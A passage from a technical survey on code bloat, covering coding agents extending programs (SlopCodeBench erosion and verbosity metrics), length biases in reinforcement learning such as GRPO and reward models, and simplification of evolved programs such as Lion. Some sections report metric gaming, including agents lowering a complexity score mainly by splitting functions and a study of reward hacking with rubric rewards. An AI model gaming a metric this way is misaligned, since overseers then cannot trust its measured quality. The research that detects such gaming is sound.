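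Another option is to alternate between improving a program and cleaning it up. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) does this with a consolidation step, in which the model merges duplicate branches and removes dead or redundant code. The system accepts the new version if two measures stay close to their old values: the final error, and how efficiently the program makes progress towards a solution. With a tolerance of ε, the rule is

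    |new error − old error| ≤ ε
    |new efficiency − old efficiency| ≤ ε × |old efficiency|

This rule does not require the new version to be shorter, so the system could accept a clean-up that adds code. It also lets small losses accumulate, because ten clean-ups in a row could each increase the error by ε. A safer rule would accept only shorter versions and compare their error with that of the program before the first clean-up.

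## Watching codebases that coding agents extend

In an evolutionary search the task stays fixed, so a program that doubles in length without scoring better has probably bloated. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands until they judge a task finished, often work on software whose requirements keep growing. A tool that searches Python files this month may have to search files in six languages next month, and should get longer as a result. A line count can't show how much of the added code the new languages required.

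Redundancy is a better guide than length. Nobody knows how long a new feature should be, but if 40 of its lines repeat 40 lines already in the program, most of them were avoidable whatever the feature was. Where the complexity sits also matters. If every new feature adds branches to the same function, a reader has to work through all of them to understand any one, even if no line is redundant.

### SlopCodeBench

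In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy and concentration in programs that agents extended repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives an extended specification and has to modify its own program. It keeps the files but not the conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

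The specifications describe the program's external behavior and leave its internal structure to the agent. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function has to rewrite much of the program later.

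The agent never sees the tests. Each checkpoint also repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an unfixed mistake counts against every version that follows. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% without the repeated tests.

### Erosion and verbosity

The measure of concentration starts from cyclomatic complexity, the count of paths that van Stein and colleagues also used. Thomas McCabe proposed it in 1976. For most functions, it is 1 plus the number of places where execution can branch, so a function with two "if" statements and one loop has a complexity of 4. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with length to give each function a mass, and define structural erosion as the share of the total mass in highly complex functions:

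    mass = complexity × √(lines of code)
    erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root keeps length from dominating, since a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Here is a small invented program:

| Function | Lines | Complexity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | 25 | 4 | 20 |
| report | 36 | 8 | 48 |
| save | 16 | 3 | 12 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. Suppose a new requirement needs four more branches. If the agent puts them inside `report`, that function might grow to 49 lines with a complexity of 12 and a mass of 84. The total mass is then 116, and erosion is 84/116, or 0.72. If the agent instead writes a separate function with 16 lines and a complexity of 5, erosion stays at 0, although this version is slightly longer.

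The example also shows that a single edit to a small program can raise erosion from 0 to 0.7 by pushing one function over the threshold, so the complexity of each function is worth logging too.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

    verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines of code

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to flag lines with wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A separate check finds code with the same structure as other code in the program. Suppose the 90-line version above has 15 flagged lines and 18 duplicated lines, including 3 that are both. Verbosity is then (15 + 18 − 3)/90, or 0.33. A feature that nobody needs could still score 0 if its code is neatly written.

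### How the programs changed

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (each is one agent's successive versions of one program), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The average complexity of the most complex function in each program rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

Verbosity rose mainly because the agents duplicated more code. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations, a measure of wasteful code per line, grew by only 0.3%. A style checker that looks at one line or one function at a time would have missed most of the increase.

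The clearest example is a program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem with eight checkpoints. The program's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92, with an increase at every checkpoint. The first version used Python's standard parser to read command-line options. The last used a handwritten loop with two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The branches all followed the same template, so a single helper function could have replaced them. Much of the other growth in `main` handled new commands, so the increase in length alone would not have shown a problem.

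### Comparison with human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
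| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Human code also tends to become more verbose, nearly as often as agent code does. The two differ more in how verbose they are and how fast their verbosity grows. The speeds are hard to compare because each step is a whole new specification for the agents but only the gap between two sampled commits for the human repositories. Many of the repositories are also mature libraries, while the agents wrote new command-line tools and small services in a few sessions. Having people solve the same 36 problems would be a fairer test.

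The rules for wasteful code may also favour the human repositories, because Orlanski and colleagues based some of them on verbose code they had observed. This objection applies less to duplication, but duplication can be deliberate. Hugging Face's *transformers* library scores 0.45 for verbosity, about the same as the agents' code, because it keeps a separate implementation for each model family. All the results are for Python.

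### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and oversized functions. Another told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it. These are the averages for three OpenAI models:

| Prompt | Checkpoints fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
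|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just solve the task | 12.2% | 0.55 | 0.37 | $0.96 |
| Avoid the listed habits | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.25 | $1.10 |
| Plan first | 8.7% | 0.41 | 0.32 | $1.04 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code then got worse at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT 5.4 with the list of habits finished with better code than it started with. The loss of correctness is less certain, because the drop from 12.2% to 9.9% is about five checkpoints out of 196 and most of it came from GPT 5.5.

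### Later models and feedback during the work

The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer versions did not always write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but it rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) later compared thirteen models and found that those that solved more tasks on DeepSWE, a test of work on whole repositories, left much less erosion on SlopCodeBench (a correlation of −0.97). Three of the thirteen were far weaker than the rest, which could account for much of the correlation's strength.

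Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested giving agents measurements while they worked. After each turn that changed code, the agent received a list of every changed function with a complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. A control group received the same general advice without the measurements. The experiment used four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems.

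The general advice alone lowered final erosion from about 0.63 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from about 0.43 to 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5. With the same advice, GPT-6 Luna still ended at 0.70. Adding the complexity list reduced erosion almost to zero for all four models, and it stayed there as the programs grew. This is the strongest evidence that agents can extend a program without concentrating complexity in a few functions.

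But an agent scores zero by definition if it keeps every function at 6 or below, which it can do by cutting long functions into pieces. Chapados and colleagues therefore merged every eligible function that the program used only once back into the code that called it, in both groups, and measured again. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained, so most of their improvement depended on splitting. Still, in 17 of the 20 largest reductions that they inspected by hand, the agent had divided the code into parts with a clear name and purpose. The total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% for those three models, which splitting alone would not explain.

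Other feedback can increase erosion. When the tool listed only the changed lines that the agent's tests did not run, erosion rose for three of the four models.

### Does erosion harm later changes?

The complexity list had no detectable effect on correctness. When agents received it together with the list of untested lines, their pass rate on SlopCodeBench's hidden tests changed by an estimated −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). A small drop in correctness is therefore possible, and there is no sign of an improvement.

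Erosion was also a poor predictor of failures in the original SlopCodeBench data. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. That doesn't make length a measure of bloat, because programs are also longer at later checkpoints, where there is more existing behaviour to preserve. Given erosion's weak correlations, the main reason to limit it is to help human readers, but neither experiment tested how well people understood the code.

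Undetected mistakes have a much clearer effect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. They compared an agent's success on the next request after the project's developers had completed the earlier ones with its success after it had completed them itself. In both cases, hidden tests confirmed that the earlier code was correct. Across eleven models, success was on average one percentage point lower when agents built on their own code. When an agent had failed an earlier request without being told, it failed the next one about twice as often.

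These chains started from existing projects, so the agents could follow a structure that people had designed. That may be why their code was a better foundation than the SlopCodeBench results suggest. Agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and 59% when they were told each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair.

### Techniques compared at equal cost

Many techniques for improving generated code use several model calls, while the baseline uses one. Kadam reviewed 628 studies and then compared ten techniques, giving each the same number of calls. The simplest was best-of-n, which generates several versions, discards those that fail the visible tests, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analysers (tools that inspect code without running it). The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines on short programming tasks. Everything in it except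 the single attempt used four calls.

| Technique | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Instruction to write good code | 20.0 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Repeated revision from analyser warnings | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

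With one call, the instruction to write good code raised the number of issues for all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines. This seems to contradict the SlopCodeBench result. The results likely differ because the SlopCodeBench prompt named particular habits, some of which the benchmark's metrics also count, while Kadam's instruction named only a general quality such as maintainability.

Revising code in response to analyser warnings removed more than 60% of the issues, but much of that gain may be specific to the analysers. A language model judge rated the revised code lower than the best-of-four code for every model, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Human ratings showed no clear difference. For three of the models, the revised code also had a pass rate 5 to 10 percentage points lower than a single attempt on HumanEval+, an older benchmark. That drop did not appear on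 contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By the point estimates, 51 improved on a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n (generating a few versions and keeping the cleanest) by more than the margin of error, which is about as many as chance would produce. Anyone who tries a new quality technique should therefore compare it with best-of-n. But most of this evidence comes from short tasks, so it gives little indication of whether the gains would last through twenty successive changes.

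### Evidence from real repositories

There is little field evidence on duplication. Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear that found a rising share of copied code and a falling share of moved or reorganised code, but treats it as weaker evidence than academic work. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their repositories before and after January 2024, when AI tools were becoming common. The median rise was 0.002 for verbosity and 0.014 for erosion. Both are small, and the comparison does not identify which projects used agents.

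There is slightly more evidence on deletion. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits by the agent OpenHands deleted fewer lines than human commits in the same projects. The agent's commits were also more likely to add over 100 lines (34% against 24%). But the sample had only 41 agent commits and 58 human ones, so each percentage represents about 14 commits.

Larger studies measured other aspects of quality, with mixed results:

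- *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises research on projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Analyser warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity, a measure that also penalises nesting, by 41%. Both increases lasted after the initial gain in speed had faded.
- *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compared 74 Java repositories that adopted agents with 77 that did not, and found 6.7% *fewer* architectural problems relative to size. A density like this can fall because a project gains code faster than it gains problems.
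- *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in code quality after adoption. Average activity in its repositories also fell from 19.2 commits a month to 7.7, which left less new code to cause a decline.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days, using a dataset of 37,623 changes proposed by five agents and by people. Developers reversed 6.1% of changes by OpenAI Codex, 14.5% of changes by Devin and 11.5% of changes by people. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per changed line than human changes did.

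That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure divides the number of follow-up commits by the size of the original change. Claude Code scored about a tenth of the human figure, but its typical change was almost ten times as long (495 lines against 52). An agent that wrote twice as much code as necessary would look better on this measure. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents much older than current ones.

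### A monitoring routine

The log below covers both kinds of decline and the undetected mistakes that did more harm in the experiments. The size and complexity figures should exclude test code, because adding tests is usually desirable.

| Log at each change | Act when |
|---|---|
| Lines added and deleted | Several changes in a row add code and delete almost none. Look for duplication before concluding that anything is wrong. |
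| Duplicated lines, compared with the whole codebase | A third copy of the same block appears, or the duplicated share rises over three changes. |
| Complexity of each changed function | A function passes 10, or rises at three changes in a row. |
| Erosion and the total number of branches | Erosion rises. If it falls while the number of branches stays the same, check whether the agent has only split functions. |
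| Results of tests that the agent can't see or edit, including all earlier ones | Any test fails. Repair the fault before the next request. |
| Cost of the change | Similar requests become steadily more expensive. |

The complexity threshold of 10 matches the one in the erosion formula. The rules about three copies or three changes are only starting points, and no experiment has tested them. The project's own history is a better guide for adjusting them than a published average, since some projects duplicate code on purpose.

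In an old codebase, the changed functions should be measured separately. When Chapados and colleagues had agents update existing projects, the complexity list lowered overall erosion by only about 0.004, because most of the code was there before the agents started. For the same reason, a project-wide average would hide a new function with a complexity of 40.

Checking complexity adds little enough overhead to do after every turn. The messages in that experiment made up about 1% or less of the tokens the agents processed. Rerunning the agent's tests to find untested lines took 33% to 44% as long as the model's own work on SlopCodeBench, so it may be better to run that check only when a request is complete.

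Restructuring triggered by the log should be a separate change with no new features. The hidden tests should give the same results before and after, and the new version should have less duplication or fewer branches, not just more functions.

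## Checking whether training rewards length

A coding agent's programs may grow because of habits it learned in training, before it was given the task. Reinforcement learning can make a model write longer answers in general, in three main ways. A reward for correct answers may put no limit on length, a learned reward may score long answers too highly, and the training formula may penalise long wrong answers less than short ones.

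Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary prose answers or the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In an October 2026 review, Kadam found no study that directly measured whether verbose reasoning produces verbose code. These length biases could contribute to the verbose code agents write, but nobody has shown that they do.

### A reward for correctness leaves length free

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution that checks the same sum three times gets the same reward as one that checks it once, so the reward doesn't penalize the repeats. If repeated checks occasionally catch a mistake, training may even encourage more of them.

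Responses can also get shorter under such a reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), two models' responses became shorter as they trained on code tasks. Some early responses had reached the token limit before producing any code, so the limit probably acted as an indirect penalty on length. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) also reports that responses quickly became shorter when only the final answer was rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length fell almost to zero. Whether responses grow under a correctness reward therefore depends on the rest of the training setup.

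### Reward models that favour long answers

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model learns to predict which answer people would prefer. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length itself.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a strong length effect in early systems. On one set of questions, training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. For conversations, 27% remained, and for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% did.

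The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Language model judges preferred the answers produced after this training to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the learned reward model. The judges may have favoured length too, but that cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the newly trained model's.

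Some newer reward models penalise length instead of rewarding it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both forms. An older model favoured the padded version, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to it. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones and removing that component before the model computed its score.

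A test on maths answers does not rule out growth elsewhere. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained chat models with one of the same five reward models. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's average answer doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On another, the average answer from the smaller Qwen3-4B grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, while the model's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

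The training questions also affect response length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the original model averaged 668 tokens on a chat benchmark. A version trained with a reward model on chat questions averaged 729, and one trained on maths questions averaged 400.

Rewards based on a checklist can have a similar effect, because a longer answer has more chances to include the listed items. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Length rose with the number of items an answer had to include, but had almost no relationship with items it had to avoid. This is a correlation, and the paper does not claim that the checklist caused the growth.

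### The length bias in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training models to reason. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a bias in GRPO's formula could also be lengthening the answers, especially the wrong ones.

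For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer's advantage measures how its reward compares with the others:

    advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of eight answers are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Correct answers then have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, and GRPO adjusts the model to increase the average, over the group, of

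    (1 ÷ L) × Σ (advantage × r)

Here L is the answer's length in tokens, and the sum runs over those tokens. The ratio r is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. (GRPO also limits how much a change in r can count, which prevents very large updates.) Since r starts at 1, the push on each token is initially the advantage divided by L:

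| Answer | Advantage | Length | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token if the divisor is always 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Correct | +1 | 100 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The penalty per token is ten times smaller for the long wrong answer, so training discourages it less. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

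Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, replaces L with a constant, as in the last column. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with each version. Answers got longer under both while rewards were rising, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the rise in rewards slowed. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO had similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

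Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, though not the direction of the effect. A longer answer has a larger divisor but also more tokens in the sum, so the total penalty in the example is the same. They attribute the effect instead to the token that ends each answer. Penalising a wrong answer makes the model less likely to stop at that point, so it tends to continue. This argument does not depend on dividing by length, so Dr. GRPO may not remove all of the pressure towards longer answers.

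They also trained a model with PPO, an older method, on four problems it never solved, and its answers still grew longer. The extra length cannot have earned any reward, so this is unusually clear evidence of growth without benefit. GRPO's bias could not have caused this growth, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is wrong.

The size of the bias also depends on the training method. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias is modest, but it is stronger in the related method GSPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, which supports the view that wrong answers contribute to the bias.

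### When longer reasoning pays for itself

Longer reasoning often raises accuracy, so growth in length is not bloat by itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares a standard model with a variant, Speciale, that was trained with a weaker length penalty. On one set of olympiad problems, the standard model reached 78.3% accuracy with 27,000 tokens per answer, and Speciale reached 84.5% with 45,000. Speciale's training data also differed, so the extra length may not explain the whole gain. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 83.3% on the same problems with 18,000 tokens, which suggests that much of Speciale's length was avoidable.

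*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers cannot locate that peak. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, one model's correct answers to a set of competition problems averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong answers 10,436, but harder problems probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

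A better test compares different amounts of the same reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning at several points and measures the accuracy of its answers from each. The shortest portion that reaches the highest accuracy is the reference, and everything after it is excess. If accuracy is 80% after 3,000 tokens and 76% after 5,000, the last 2,000 tokens used more compute and may have made the answers worse. Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates that decline, so the chosen point needs to be tested on a second set of samples.

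In Li and colleagues' results, GRPO training lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2025 contest, the same training raised accuracy from 39.4% to 44.7% and shortened the answers.

Useless length can also appear without a change in training. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that storing a model's numbers with fewer bits generally lowers accuracy and lengthens its reasoning. A penalty on overthinking shortened the reasoning, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in most cases.

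### What length penalties cost

The simplest length penalty subtracts λ × L from the reward, where L is the answer's length, like the fixed penalty per node in genetic programming. In GRPO, even a tiny λ can strongly reward short wrong answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four with 500 tokens and four with 1,500. Their rewards are −500λ and −1,500λ, with a standard deviation of 500λ. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive λ. Training then pushes the model towards the short wrong answers as strongly as it would push it towards correct answers in a group where half were correct.

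Many systems avoid this by penalising only correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. Li and colleagues instead divide the reward by a factor that depends on length:

    adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × L ÷ mean length of the group)

With their setting of α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. They also discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward, because in those groups the formula would discourage correct answers that are longer than average.

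Their comparison shows how much the choice of penalty matters:

| Training | AIME 2024 (hard) | MATH500 (easier) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Subtracted penalty, correct answers only | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
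| Li and colleagues' method | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

Fixed limits removed mostly useless tokens on the easier problems but useful reasoning on the hard ones. The subtracted penalty, shown in the table row at its stronger setting, did the reverse. Li and colleagues' method also shortened responses to programming tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored within a point of the GRPO version. The token counts cover whole responses, so they do not show whether the code itself became shorter.

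In other results, the loss of accuracy ranges from large to almost none. In *Length Value Model* (2026), a model trained with a length penalty used 15% fewer tokens than the original on AIME 2025, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 51%. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) cut tokens by up to half while keeping the accuracy that the model had before training, but this meant missing the accuracy gains that weaker penalties allowed. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. Some of the loss may come from the training method, since *DLER* (2025) recovered lost accuracy by changing how it normalised rewards and selected questions, while keeping a simple length limit.

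A length penalty can also cause problems that don't show up in answer length or the main accuracy score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small chat model with a reward model. Answers became shorter as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

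Developers can also use length penalties to offer a choice of reasoning effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek created by training with different length penalties and context limits.

### How this differs from a biased variation operator

A reward model that favours long answers resembles selection that favours large programs. In the terms of Price's theorem, length and reward covary positively. GRPO's division by length is closer to the protection explanation of bloat. Extra tokens reduce the per-token penalty on a wrong answer, much as inactive code makes crossover less likely to hit effective code.

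Growth persists differently, however, because GRPO discards each answer and keeps only the change in the model's parameters.

The direct way to test GRPO for length bias is to train two copies of the same model, one with the division by length and one without, and compare the lengths of their answers at equal accuracy. Switching off selection exposes an operator that inflates programs, but giving every answer the same reward would hide GRPO's bias, because every advantage would be zero. Random rewards would not reveal it either, because each answer would be as likely to gain as to lose and the updates would cancel on average.

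### Checks to run during training

- **Log the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.** Use a fixed set of questions, and record accuracy and the share of answers that reach the token limit. In one run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens while wrong ones climbed to between 9,000 and 12,000. The reward penalised length only in correct answers, so nothing in it opposed the growth of wrong ones.
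- **Read the code that computes the loss.** Liu and colleagues found a division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they listed, although PPO's formula does not include one.
- **Cut the reasoning short when length rises but accuracy does not.** If earlier stopping points give equally good answers at successive checkpoints, and the excess is growing, the model is learning to write useless tokens.
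- **Give the reward model padded answers.** Include the kinds of question used in training, and check for a penalty on length as well as a preference for it.
- **After adding a penalty, test easy and hard questions separately.** Lamparth and colleagues also recommend tracking confidence and flattery in the trained model's own answers. They prove that scores on a fixed set of existing answers cannot show whether a fix removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.
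- **Count finished code or proofs separately from reasoning.** Compare checkpoints on tasks that all of them solve, using the same tests or proof checker. If reasoning grows while the finished programs stay the same size, training has made the model slower and more expensive to run, but it has not made the code harder to read.

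## Shortening a finished program

Even a search with good size controls usually leaves code that its program doesn't need. Simplification removes that code once the search is over, so it cannot get in the search's way. It has four steps:

1. Remove code that the output does not depend on.
2. Merge parts that compute the same thing.
3. Try deleting or replacing parts that matter only slightly.
4. Check the result against the original program.

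Steps 1 and 2 can preserve the program's behaviour exactly, but step 3 usually changes it a little. It therefore makes sense to do steps 1 and 2 first and leave the judgement calls in step 3 until the program is shorter. Repeating the steps often helps, because one cut can reveal another.

### Tracking what the output depends on

Step 1 can remove most of a program's statements. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports searches at Google that used evolution to look for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Every program was a list of statements, and the first population consisted of copies of AdamW, a standard optimiser. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement. Towards the end of five searches, each covering 300,000 programs, an average of 69.8% of the statements had no effect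 on the output.

Chen and colleagues allowed these redundant statements on purpose. Each mutation affects only one statement, so deleting redundant statements during the search would block improvements that need several mutations, much as breaking ties by size can. The system skipped them when it ran a program, so they took little computing time.

To find the redundant statements, the system tracked dependencies. Each input starts with an empty set, because it depends on no statement. The system then goes through the program in order. The set for each new result contains the current line, plus the sets of all the values that the line reads. In this invented program, x is the input and the final value of a is the output:

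| Line | Statement | Lines that the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = x × x | 1 |
| 2 | b = x + 7 | 2 |
| 3 | c = a + 1 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | b = b × a | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | a = c × x | 1, 3, 5 |

The output depends only on lines 1, 3 and 5, so lines 2 and 4 can be removed. A cruder check that removes a line only if no later line uses its result would keep line 2 at first, because line 4 uses it.

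Dependency tracking finds only structurally ineffective code, so it would keep a useless term such as x − x in line 3.

### From the raw program to Lion

The search's best-known result is an optimiser called Lion. Its raw program had 21 statements, and dependency tracking removes eight of them, or 38%, which is well below the average for the search. One of the eight subtracts a variable from itself, and two overwrite the learning rate after its last use.

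The main calculation in the remaining 13 statements is short when written as formulas. Here w is a weight, g is its gradient (how the error responds to that weight), and v is a running average of past gradients that the program stores between training steps:

    g = arcsin(clip(g))
    m = 0.1g + 0.9v
    v = −0.109g + 1.109m
    update = rate × (m ÷ √(m × m) + 0.46w)

Lion itself is shorter still, with λ as a setting that the user chooses:

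    update = rate × (sign(0.1g + 0.9v) + λw)
    v = 0.01g + 0.99v

Some of the changes between the two are exact, and others are not:

| Change | Statements left | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove statements that no output depends on | 13 | Yes |
| Multiply by the learning rate once, not separately for each term | 12 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Remove a hyperbolic cosine | 11 | Yes, because the next training step overwrites its result unread |
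| Replace m ÷ √(m × m) with the sign of m | 9 | Yes, unless m is zero |
| Remove clip and arcsin | 7 | No |
| Let the user set the learning rate's fixed multiplier | 6 | Yes, if the user keeps the old value |
| Update v directly from g, with a factor of 0.99 | 6 | No |

Dependency tracking did not flag the hyperbolic cosine as unused because the program returns its result as an output. It is only clear that nothing uses the result when you look at two consecutive training steps. Removing it left one stored number per weight, where AdamW needs two. For one image model, Lion needed 8 processor chips, while AdamW needed at least 16.

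Chen and colleagues removed clip and arcsin as a judgement call, because they saw "no quality drop" without them. Clip shrinks only gradients that are too large, so it changes how much each gradient counts in the running average and can change the sign of m. Shrinking every gradient equally would not change the sign.

The change to v is approximate. Substituting the formula for m into the formula for v gives a factor of 1.109 × 0.9, or about 0.998. Chen and colleagues round the two constants to 1.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.99, Lion's default. The average reaches back roughly 560 training steps with a factor of 0.998, but only about 100 with 0.99. The case for 0.99 therefore rests on how well Lion performs, not on equivalence to the evolved program.

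Lion did perform well in many of those tests. A standard image model trained from scratch reached 77.4% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. On some large language and image-text datasets, the difference was not statistically significant.

Approximate cuts like these need tests on realistic tasks. The search scored programs on tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger, and many programs overfitted the small tasks. A statement that makes no difference in a short test could still matter in a long one. (Part of the work can be automatic: Chen and colleagues note that evolution with insertions switched off will also find statements that barely matter.)

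Lion has not replaced AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, says AdamW is still the reference and lists Lion among the alternatives. It also warns that the reported gains of new optimisers can shrink in fairer or larger comparisons.

### Merging parts that give the same output

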